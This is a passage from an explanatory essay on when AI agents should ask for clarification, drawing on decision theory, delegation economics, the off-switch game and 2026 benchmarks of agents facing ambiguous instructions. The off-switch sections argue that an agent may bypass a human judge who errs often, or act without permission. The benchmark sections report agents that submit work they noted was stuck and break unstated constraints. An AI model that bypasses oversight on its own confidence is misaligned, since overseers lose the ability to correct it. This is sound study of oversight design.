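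Horvitz first compares acting with doing nothing. The program may act or not, and the user may want the service or not, which gives four outcomes. Acting is better when the probability that the user wants the service is above a threshold, which depends on how much the user values each outcome. Adding the option of asking a question usually creates two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one.

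As an invented example, suppose an appointment is worth 10 if the user wants it and −8 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first is worth 8 if the user wants an appointment and −1 if not, because the question interrupts them. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 0.11, ask if it is between 0.11 and 0.78, and act if it is above 0.78. If LookOut couldn't ask, it should act above 0.44.

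The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted appointment might do 20 units of harm and an unwanted question 4. LookOut should then ask only when the probability that the user wants an appointment is between 0.33 and 0.89. Horvitz notes that failing to provide a wanted service does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting.

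When LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it took a smaller step by opening the calendar at the most likely week and letting the user choose. Opening the right week requires less certainty than creating an appointment and still saves the user some work.

Doctors had used a similar scheme for years. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* recounts that Pauker and colleagues described two thresholds in 1980. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify testing, and above the higher one, a doctor should treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that these thresholds depend partly on the test's accuracy. A less accurate test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile, much as a lower q narrows the range in which asking is worthwhile for an agent.

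The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria with suspected lung cancer. A doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

### Where do the numbers come from?

The values of 10, 2 and 190 are invented, and a real manager would struggle to supply better ones. Doctors have not solved this problem either. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no consensus on how best to determine the probability at which to start treatment, despite several attempts to measure it.

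Rough numbers are often enough, though. At 95 per cent confidence, with G = 10 and c = 1, the agent should ask whenever L is greater than 10. It only needs to know that the loss from misdirecting a confidential email exceeds the gain from delivering it correctly, not whether that loss is 100 or 400. Precise estimates matter mainly when the decision is close to the threshold.

The manager can also answer an easier question, which is how many interruptions they would accept to prevent one mistake. This adapts Raiffa and Schlaifer's suggestion of valuing an awkward consequence by asking what the decision-maker would pay to avoid it. If the manager would accept 200 questions to prevent one misdirected email, the ratio of G + L to c is 200, and the threshold is 1 − 1/200, or 0.995. For the link, the corresponding number is 12. Most managers could probably say which number is closer to their own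 view.

Horvitz let users skip the calculation and set LookOut's thresholds directly. This is simpler, but the threshold still implies some view of the costs and benefits, and it fits only the situation the user had in mind. If a user set one threshold of 0.95 for everything the agent sends, the agent would ask needless questions about links and, whenever it was 97 per cent sure, send emails it should have asked about. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise agents that ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed level, because developers have to retune that level for each task and each cost of asking.

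Errors in p can do more damage than errors in L. Suppose an agent is 99.6 per cent sure but is right only 95 per cent of the time. It will calculate that emailing the contract yields an average of 9.2 units, more than the 9 from asking, and send it, even though the true average is zero. The rule therefore works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that things it considers 95 per cent likely turn out true about 95 per cent of the time. One way to check is to compare its past estimates with what happened.

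The problem is harder when the agent hasn't thought of every reading. The manager may mean a third Jordan who isn't in the contacts list, or a different contract. *Value of Information: Four Examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the "small world" assumption in decision analysis, that one's model is complete and unbiased. It adds that when people choose a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking one, and that they can't predict very well what their first research will find. This gives an agent reason to value open questions somewhat more than the calculation suggests. The manager is more likely to mention the third Jordan if asked "Who should get this?" than if asked "Client or finance?"

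### Looking only one question ahead

Dong and colleagues give a general rule for real tasks, which can have many readings and many possible questions. For each question, the agent estimates the value of the best action after each possible answer, averages these values weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts both the value of acting now and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest positive total, updates its beliefs and repeats. When no question has a positive total, it acts.

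At each step, this procedure values a question as though the agent would act immediately after the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a similar shortcut because planning a whole conversation optimally requires too much computation. The shortcut can make an agent give up too early.

Suppose an agent must deliver something to Jordan, and there are four equally likely Jordans: one in sales and one in legal at the client firm, and the same at a supplier. A correct delivery earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and halting scores 0. The agent can ask only yes-or-no questions, each of which subtracts 1 point. Guessing now would score −5 on average, so halting is better. One question, such as whether Jordan works for the client, would leave two candidates. Guessing between them would score 0 on average, no better than halting, so the question seems worthless and the agent doesn't ask it. But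 a second question would identify the right Jordan, so asking both would score 10 − 2 = 8 points.

The effect is smaller in Howard's bidding example, where learning both the company's own cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, compared with 28/96 for the sum of their separate values. A company that knows both can bid just below its rival whenever that price covers its own cost, and stay out otherwise.

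An agent can reduce this problem by valuing a short series of questions together, or by finding one question that replaces several. With the four Jordans, asking "Which Jordan do you mean?" interrupts the manager once instead of twice. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because these have a limited set of answers to evaluate. A multiple-choice question listing all four Jordans would fit that restriction and yield 9 units.

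## When should the better-informed party decide?

The ask threshold treats the principal as a source of answers that are right with some probability. But the agent and the principal usually each know something the other doesn't. The company commander at the broken bridge can see that the ford is open, while the brigade commander knows why the brigade has to cross by noon. Either could decide well if the other shared what they know.

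Economists have studied this problem in firms, where the head office knows the strategy and a division manager knows the market. They call the lower-ranking person the "agent", but we use "subordinate" here to avoid confusion with AI agents.

### Why reports lose detail

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Economists call such reports cheap talk, because sending any message costs nothing. When the two want different things, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

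Suppose the brigade has to postpone its crossing. The right delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to one hour, and only the company commander, who is watching the ford, knows what it is. The brigade commander wants exactly the right delay, but the company commander, whose soldiers cross first, always wants six minutes more. Each commander's loss is the square of the difference, in hours, between the delay they want and the delay they get.

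If the brigade commander believed exact figures, the company commander would add six minutes to each. The brigade commander would learn to subtract six, so the company commander would add twelve, and so on. A coarser report avoids this. The company commander says only whether the right delay is under or over 18 minutes, and the brigade commander waits 9 minutes in the first case and 39 in the second. If the right delay is exactly 18 minutes, the company commander would like 24, which is 15 minutes away from both. The company commander therefore prefers the 9-minute wait when the right delay is under 18 minutes and the 39-minute wait when it is over, and has no reason to misreport.

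The cut-off follows from a rule that Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* for this standard case, known as uniform-quadratic. Each boundary between ranges equals twice the previous boundary, minus the one before that, plus 4b, where b is the difference in aims, here 0.1 hours. With endpoints at 0 and 1, the rule allows one boundary between them, at 0.3. Adding another would push the first below zero, so a believable report can distinguish at most two ranges.

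The vagueness hurts both officers. The brigade commander's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, and the company commander's is about 0.041. With exact, honest reports, these losses would fall to 0 and 0.01. The company commander would therefore gain from promising to be honest, but the brigade commander would have no reason to believe the promise.

When aims agree, the sender can reveal everything. When they differ slightly, the sender may still tell the truth if there are only a few possible answers. Suppose the right delay could only be 0, 15, 30 or 45 minutes, all equally likely, and a company commander wanted six minutes more than the right delay. The commander would still tell the truth, because claiming 15 when the truth was 0 would bring a delay nine minutes longer than the commander wanted, while the truth would bring one only six minutes shorter. Many of an agent's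 questions also have only a few possible answers. A manager asked "Client or finance?" can't shade the answer slightly towards finance, but one asked how large a discount should be can easily shade the figure.

### Handing over the decision

The brigade commander could also let the company commander set the delay. The delay would always be six minutes too long, but the brigade commander would lose less from that than from deciding on a vague report.

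| Who decides | Brigade commander's expected loss |
|---|---|
| The company commander | 0.010 |
| The brigade commander, after the most informative report | 0.031 |
| The brigade commander, with no report | 0.083 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed subordinate than by asking for a report, as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the river example, the brigade commander should delegate if the two commanders' aims differ by less than about 17 minutes. Beyond that, it is better to ignore the company commander and wait half an hour. If the brigade commander already knew the right delay to within a 20-minute range, picking the middle of that range would also be slightly better than delegating.

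Delegation's advantage over asking for a report depends on the kind of decision. For yes-or-no decisions, *Accept or reject* finds that when the principal is uninformed, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2023) reaches a similar result for settings with many possible actions and much that is unknown. It identifies an equilibrium in which the expert's advice leads to exactly the action the expert would have chosen with full authority.

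### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The principal picks their own favourite if they succeed, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse.

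In an invented example, the principal's best project is worth 1 to the principal, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.8 on average. The principal has a 50 per cent chance of finding out which project is best, and the subordinate has a 30 per cent chance. Ignoring the effort of investigating, keeping authority yields 0.62 on average and delegating yields 0.59. But delegating gives the subordinate more reason to investigate, because nobody can overrule the subordinate's choice, and gives the principal less. If the subordinate's chance rises to 80 per cent and the principal's falls to 30, delegating yields 0.70.

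This argument for delegation applies poorly to AI agents. It works because people find investigation tiring and are less willing to do it when they may be overruled. A developer can have an agent search the manager's old emails even if the manager may later overrule it.

The rubber-stamping carries over much better, because it comes from the principal's limits. Aghion and Tirole show that overloaded principals approve many proposals that don't suit them, and that they check less carefully the more urgent the decision is. A principal who trusts the subordinate enough doesn't check at all. A manager who receives 40 approval requests a day has formal authority over all 40 but real authority over perhaps three. Subordinates with unwelcome proposals may even gain by submitting them late. An agent that happens to ask five minutes before a deadline gets the same cursory check, even if it has no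 such motive.

They also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, that resembles report and proceed. The subordinate starts without approval. The principal can stop the work later, but stopping it causes some loss, so the principal will do so only if letting it continue would be worse. This arrangement suits the revocable link, but it amounts to full delegation for the emailed attachment, which can't be recalled.

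### Deferring before acting: the off-switch game

The models above concern people with different aims. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants only what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action. It can take the action, switch itself off, or tell the human what it would like to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

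Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 4 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly yields 8 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could turn out either way.

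If the judge errs with probability e in both directions, deferring yields:

**0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e**

This exceeds 4 only when e is below one third. If the human is a worse judge than that, a robot devoted to the human's interests would do better to bypass the human. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

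This limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will defer only to a judge who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If that robot is actually right only 80 per cent of the time, it will still bypass a judge who errs 10 per cent of the time, and its average payoff will be 4 instead of 6.8. An overconfident agent is therefore hard to correct. Making agents deliberately unsure does not solve the problem, because the researchers found that too much uncertainty lowers the value an agent can produce, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

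The kind of error matters as well as the rate. The researchers model a judge who errs less often when more is at stake. In one setting, this judge wrongly stops 27 per cent of good actions and wrongly allows 12 per cent of bad ones, and deferring yields about 5.4. A judge who approves everything makes fewer mistakes overall (20 per cent against 24), but deferring to that judge yields only 4, the same as not asking.

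Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes a principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. The off-switch game seems to conflict with this finding, but its assumptions are different. Dessein's principal knows less than the subordinate and wants something different, so a subordinate who fears a veto has reason to propose whatever will be approved. In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth and the robot wants the same outcome. A manager approving a recipient is close to the human in that game, but one approving a technical choice they don't understand is closer to Dessein's principal, at least in what they know.

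The game attaches no penalty to deferring, though. If interrupting the human carries a penalty of 1 in the example, the judge's error rate must be below a quarter for deferring to be the better choice. The game also has only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the game as one in which nature first sets the action's value and only the human sees it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this setting is artificial and proposes a model in which one player's move gives the other information.

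### When each side holds half the facts

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which.

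| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Not running the code gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks "May I run this?" without describing the code, the user's best policy is to agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since a mistake with it is mild, and asks only about the newer code. Garber and colleagues show that no policy does better without further communication. Even an assistant that shares the aims of a perfectly rational user should therefore sometimes act without permission.

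Their other results show that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. In the example, the assistant could say "This code works only on version 2.0. Shall I run it?" and let the user decide, or ask "Which version do you have?" and decide by itself. Both yield 2, twice as much as the bare request for permission.

An agent can therefore combine its knowledge with the principal's by describing the situation and letting the principal decide, or by asking for what the principal knows and deciding itself. The better choice is usually whichever takes less explaining. "Which Jordan?" needs a one-word answer, while a manager would have to read a month of emails to approve the recipient on the evidence. The crew at Kunduz needed to describe the situation and let the ground commander decide, because they had seen what the commander did not know.

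Partial remedies have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often under the best policy. Allowing limited communication could have the same effect. Developers therefore can't assume that giving the user more information will make an agent defer more. These results assume that getting an answer from the human takes no time or effort, and that there is only one decision to make.

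### When aims agree but actions have to fit together

Parties who share an aim can still have reason to ask each other questions. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory for groups whose members want the same result but have different information. They looked for the best set of rules for how each member should act on what only that member observes. *Communication and Influence* uses their model to study groups in which communication takes effort.

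Suppose the company learns that it should cross 30 minutes later than planned, but it can't reach the artillery, which will fire on the original schedule. The loss is the square of the minutes by which the company misses the right time, plus the square of the minutes by which it is out of sync with the artillery. Keeping to the plan loses 900, and so does crossing 30 minutes late. Crossing 15 minutes late loses 450. If the company could get a message through, both units would delay by 30 minutes and lose nothing.

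Now let being out of step be three times as bad. The company should then cross only seven and a half minutes late, and the loss rises to 675. The greater the need to fit together, the less a member should act on private knowledge, and the more a message is worth. This is the doctrinal worry about desynchronisation in numbers. (Compromise suits only quantities such as time. Nobody can usefully cross halfway between a bridge and a ford.)

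This also applies to AI agents whenever other people rely on what they change. An agent may correctly infer that the manager wants a later delivery date and put it in the contract while the invoicing team still works from the old date. The agent needs to tell the invoicing team about the change. Asking the manager would only confirm what the agent already knew.

*Simon Says?* (Rantakari, 2019) contrasts firms in which subordinates share information and carry out a plan themselves with firms in which a superior gathers all the information and issues instructions. The choice is harder when the parties' aims differ. According to *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009), sharing control with a subordinate can improve communication when their activities complement each other but worsens it when they are substitutes.

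### When only the principal knows the intent

Delegation did so well in the delay example because the subordinate had the missing knowledge. When an agent doesn't know what its principal wants, the principal has the missing knowledge, so letting the better-informed party decide means letting the principal decide.

Suppose a user wants a report between zero and ten pages long, with all lengths equally likely, and the agent tends to write one page too many. With ten pages counted as 1, the difference in aims is again 0.1. By the same arithmetic, the user's expected loss is about 0.093 if the agent doesn't ask. If it asks but still adds its extra page, the user will learn to understate the length to compensate, and the loss is about 0.041 at best. If the agent follows the answer, the user can give the exact length and lose nothing. An agent may reasonably question an answer that looks like a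 mistake, but it shouldn't weigh the principal's stated wishes against its own taste.

Principals can also withhold information. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*, model a chief executive and a division manager who each have private information. Because the manager wants a larger division than is best for the firm, neither tells the other everything. Similarly, a person who finds an AI agent too slow may mark every request "urgent", and the agent then can't tell which requests really are. *Delegation and Consultation with Contingent Information* points to a related difficulty, that people report differently when they don't know how the other side will use the report. An agent can reduce this uncertainty by saying what it will do with each answer.

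Sometimes the principal can't state their intent at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people can't write down everything they value but can still judge a proposed action. That assumption favours showing the principal a draft or a specific plan over asking "What do you want?" Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build their method on a related game, in which the user and the assistant share one reward.

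Most of these models also assume that both sides know how far their aims differ, but a new user knows little about an agent's habits. Someone who wants a five-page report but expects the agent to pad it may ask for three pages, and an agent that follows instructions exactly will deliver three.

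## How do AI agents handle ambiguous instructions in tests?

When a manager asks an agent to send a contract to Jordan and the contacts list has two Jordans, the agent can fail in four ways. It may not notice that there are two. It may notice and guess anyway. It may ask a question that doesn't settle which Jordan to choose, such as "Is the contract ready to send?" Or it may ask which Jordan the manager means, get a clear reply, and not act on it. Any of these can send the contract to the wrong person, but they need different remedies, so the most useful tests measure them separately.

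In most tests, researchers take tasks that agents can already do, remove part of the instructions, and let the agent ask for the missing information. A second language model plays the user. Each task comes with a way to check the result, so the researchers can measure how much the success rate falls when the information is removed and how much it recovers when the agent can ask.

### What asking recovers

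In a study of coding agents presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model shorten 500 bug reports from open-source software, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents then tried to fix each bug with the full report, the short report alone, or the short report and a simulated user who had the full one. In the last condition, the prompt required the agent to ask the simulated user questions.

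The six models, all from 2024 and 2025, did significantly better when they asked questions than when they had only the short report, but none matched its results with the full report. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-report success rate, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of longer tasks. A language model split each instruction into pieces and estimated how much the task depended on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on the incomplete instructions. They classed the missing information as critical if the agents always failed and as harmless if the agents always succeeded. This method tests whether a gap matters instead of relying on how vague the wording looks.

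The table shows results from February 2026 for 100 tool-using tasks. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@3.

| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
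| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many for each point gained. On software repair, GPT-5.2's score rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent of attempts and did not improve. On office tasks in a simulated company, no model gained more than about seven points. Missing information was not the only problem there, because these models passed only 54 to 69 per cent of the office tasks even with full instructions.

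### Gaps that appear during the work

In both of these studies, the information was missing from the start, whereas *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides gaps that agents mostly run into as they work, such as the undefined phrase "quick pit stops". Its 300 tasks, half database queries and half software changes, contain 1,131 gaps in total. The researchers kept a task only if agents almost never passed it without asking but usually passed it when given all the answers.

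To check that the gaps were hidden, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the instructions for the database tasks without access to the databases. It found 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore the databases.

Agents put their questions to a simulated colleague, who answers only if the question concerns one of the registered gaps and otherwise returns "irrelevant question". The score, Ask-F1, combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that those questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

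**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Suppose a task has four gaps, and three agents approach it differently:

| Questions asked | Relevant questions | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 8% | 100% | 15% |

An ordinary average would give the agent that asked 50 questions a score of 54 per cent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two percentages, so an agent can't earn a good score by asking about everything. But Ask-F1 weights all gaps equally and all needless questions equally, so a question about the revocable link would count as much as one about the confidential attachment.

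These were the results in April 2026:

| Model | Queries: pass@3 with full information | Queries: pass@3 when it had to ask | Queries: Ask-F1 | Software: pass@3 with full information | Software: pass@3 when it had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
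| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

The pass rates make the agents' judgement look worse than it was, because an agent passes only if it resolves every gap. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 41 per cent of attempts.

### Newer models

The April scores are out of date. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, Gemini 4 Argon 62.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0. The figures are unlabelled, but nearly all of them match a whole number of tasks out of 300, so they are almost certainly pass@3 rates rather than Ask-F1 scores.

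Comparing these scores with the April table would exaggerate the progress. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 24 per cent across both kinds of task in April but scored 38.3 per cent in the December ranking, which suggests that something in the procedure changed. The improvement within the December ranking is still large. GPT-5.4 scored 9.7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, while Claude Fable 5 scored 56.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3. Some of this improvement may come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public, but the ranking contains no evidence that any developer trained on them.

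Models are still worse at asking for clarification than at solving tasks. According to Scale Labs, on 22 October Claude Opus 5 had solved 99.4 per cent of the software tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, but scored 57.0 per cent on HiL-Bench. The pass@3 measure also allows three attempts at each task, whereas an agent sending a contract for a manager usually gets only one. The hypothetical agent that resolves 80 per cent of gaps would pass 79 per cent of tasks on this measure, about the same as the leading model, while failing more than half of its individual attempts.

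### Not noticing the doubt

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether models ask at the right times when asking is optional. Each agent received either a full report or a shortened one, along with one of three prompts that varied in how strongly they encouraged questions.

With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask for clarification on 44 per cent of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8 per cent of the full ones. The strongest encouragement to ask reduced these errors to 18 and 3 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate encouragement cut missed questions from 81 to 9 per cent but raised needless ones from 0 to 24 per cent. Under the strongest encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 94 per cent of the shortened reports and 93 per cent of the full ones, so its questions did not indicate which reports were incomplete. DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more the prompt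 encouraged it to ask, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all.

How agents fail also depends on which part of the instructions is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models 20,160 times on 48 tasks in October 2026. They made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous in some versions and removed them in others. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it may read. Agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs with full instructions. With the goal missing, success fell to 12.5 per cent, mostly because agents didn't complete the task. With a constraint missing, they completed 77.5 per cent of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke the missing rule every time they completed a task.

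That last result is partly due to the test's design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been told. But the agents could have asked, and they rarely did. The simulated user never replied in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of asking by giving each run that contained a question the average result from fully instructed runs. This raised estimated success by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only 3 when a constraint was. If answers would have raised success to about 76 per cent, the agents must have asked in roughly a third of the runs missing a goal and only about one in 25 of the runs missing a constraint.

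A missing goal is hard to overlook because the agent doesn't know what to produce, but an agent can finish the work without noticing a missing prohibition. Officers similarly left anti-goals out of their statements of intent and had trouble recognising what a commander didn't want. If a manager says nothing about confidentiality, an agent probably won't bring it up.

### Noticing and guessing

An agent that notices a gap may still not act on it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. In 45 per cent of the cases this classifier labelled as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex more often failed by acting confidently on a wrong belief, with no sign that they had noticed anything missing.

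Search questions show how evidence of ambiguity can pile up without leading to a question. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, planted 463 ambiguities in 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that require several searches in a row. At an ambiguous step, for example, two people may fit the same description, and one clue from the user settles which is meant. The researchers compared what agents did at 146 of these steps in June 2026:

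| What the agent did | Steps it got right |
|---|---|
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

Many of these agents had probably learned from repeated searches that there were several candidates. The comparison doesn't fairly test the three approaches, because agents chose which one to use and may have searched longest on the hardest steps. The simulated user also had a clue ready that was certain to help. Still, agents that searched before asking did very well, while those that searched instead of asking did worse than those that guessed early.

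Telling agents to watch for ambiguity helped them notice it. Across ten models, the F1 score for detecting ambiguity, which like Ask-F1 penalises both missed and needless questions, rose from 45.3 to 64.9 per cent. But the share of correct answers rose only from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent. An agent has to get every step right to reach the answer, so one that notices an additional ambiguity often still fails at a later step. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score rose by 20 points, while its accuracy fell by one point.

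Agents detected false statements in a question more easily than descriptions that fitted several people or things, which is the kind of problem the two Jordans pose. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is because a false statement contradicts what the agent finds, while each possible match looks fine by itself.

An agent can also guess correctly, and an ordinary test counts that as good work. *EgoUseBench* (November 2026) tests agents that use websites with a first-person view of the user's surroundings. It includes 28 tasks in which the user's request may fit several items. The researchers reviewed each success to see whether the agent had enough information when it chose. In 38 of the 44 successes by the models Terra and Gemini, at least two items still fit the request at that point.

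However, the agents guessed correctly far more often than a coin toss between two items would. Even if all 12 of the two models' failures were also guesses, 38 of 50 guesses were right. The agents may have had weak evidence that the reviewers didn't count as decisive, or the intended item may often have been the obvious choice. A guess that is right about three-quarters of the time might be acceptable for the revocable link but not for the confidential attachment, yet the final score is the same in both cases.

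Most of these tests also don't distinguish a silent guess from one that the agent reports. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, does so by classifying each response by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap in the instructions. A stated assumption lets the user correct a wrong guess.

### Asking a poor question

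Knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask are separate skills. In tests by Tao and colleagues, Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, and 89.5 per cent of its questions got it past the step in doubt. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but only 60.7 per cent of its questions did so.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 asked questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, that were too general to get useful answers. DeepSeek-V2 asked questions that were too specific, about details of the code that a user was unlikely to know. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there, mainly how the program should behave. By one measure, it got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

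Newer models still ask many questions that aren't about the missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24 per cent concerned something the user had left out, 53 per cent something the user had already stated, and 23 per cent no requirement at all. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5 per cent of cases (23.0 and 11.8 per cent respectively).

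Some questions about things already stated were reasonable. Agents asked a question 78 per cent of the time when users had asked to review an action before the agent took it, mostly to confirm the action, but only 16 per cent of the time when users had told them to go ahead. Agents evidently respond to explicit instructions about when to check in, even though they are poor at judging this themselves.

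Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in the questions was asking several things at once. A language model graded the questions and flagged at least one quality problem in 97 per cent of GPT-5.2's attempts that included a question. This grading may be too harsh, because although a person may overlook part of a compound question, one message with three clear questions interrupts them less than three messages do.

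### Ignoring the answer

Some agents ask for clarification but don't use the answer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked the simulated user which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same files anyway. It fixed 52.4 per cent of the faults for which it had asked for file locations and 55.4 per cent of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the record of the agent's actions clearly shows the unnecessary searches.

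Ignoring answers seems less common than the other failures. In the study by Pu and colleagues, the judge found that agents failed to use the answer in 7 to 15 per cent of attempts that included a question, and misinterpreted it in 8 to 30 per cent. A low success rate after asking doesn't always mean that the agent ignored the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got nearly the same amount of information from their questions, but Sonnet fixed many more faults because it was better at programming.

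The cleanest way to test whether agents use answers is to give them the missing information without waiting for them to ask, which removes the first three failures from the result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026) did this in its timing experiment. In tool-using tasks, agents given an early answer about the goal came within two percentage points of the 80 per cent they achieved with full instructions. When the early answer was about which data to use, they fell 11 points short of the 57 per cent they achieved with full instructions.

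### When the answer comes too late

That experiment used 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks, up to four models and more than 6,000 runs. The researchers prevented the models from asking questions and inserted the missing information as a message from the user, phrased as something the user should have mentioned earlier. In the tool-using tasks, information about the goal lost its value fastest. The table gives pass@3 for the other combinations, except for missing constraints in office work, where every result was zero.

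| Task and missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Tool use: context | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Office work: goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Office work: input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
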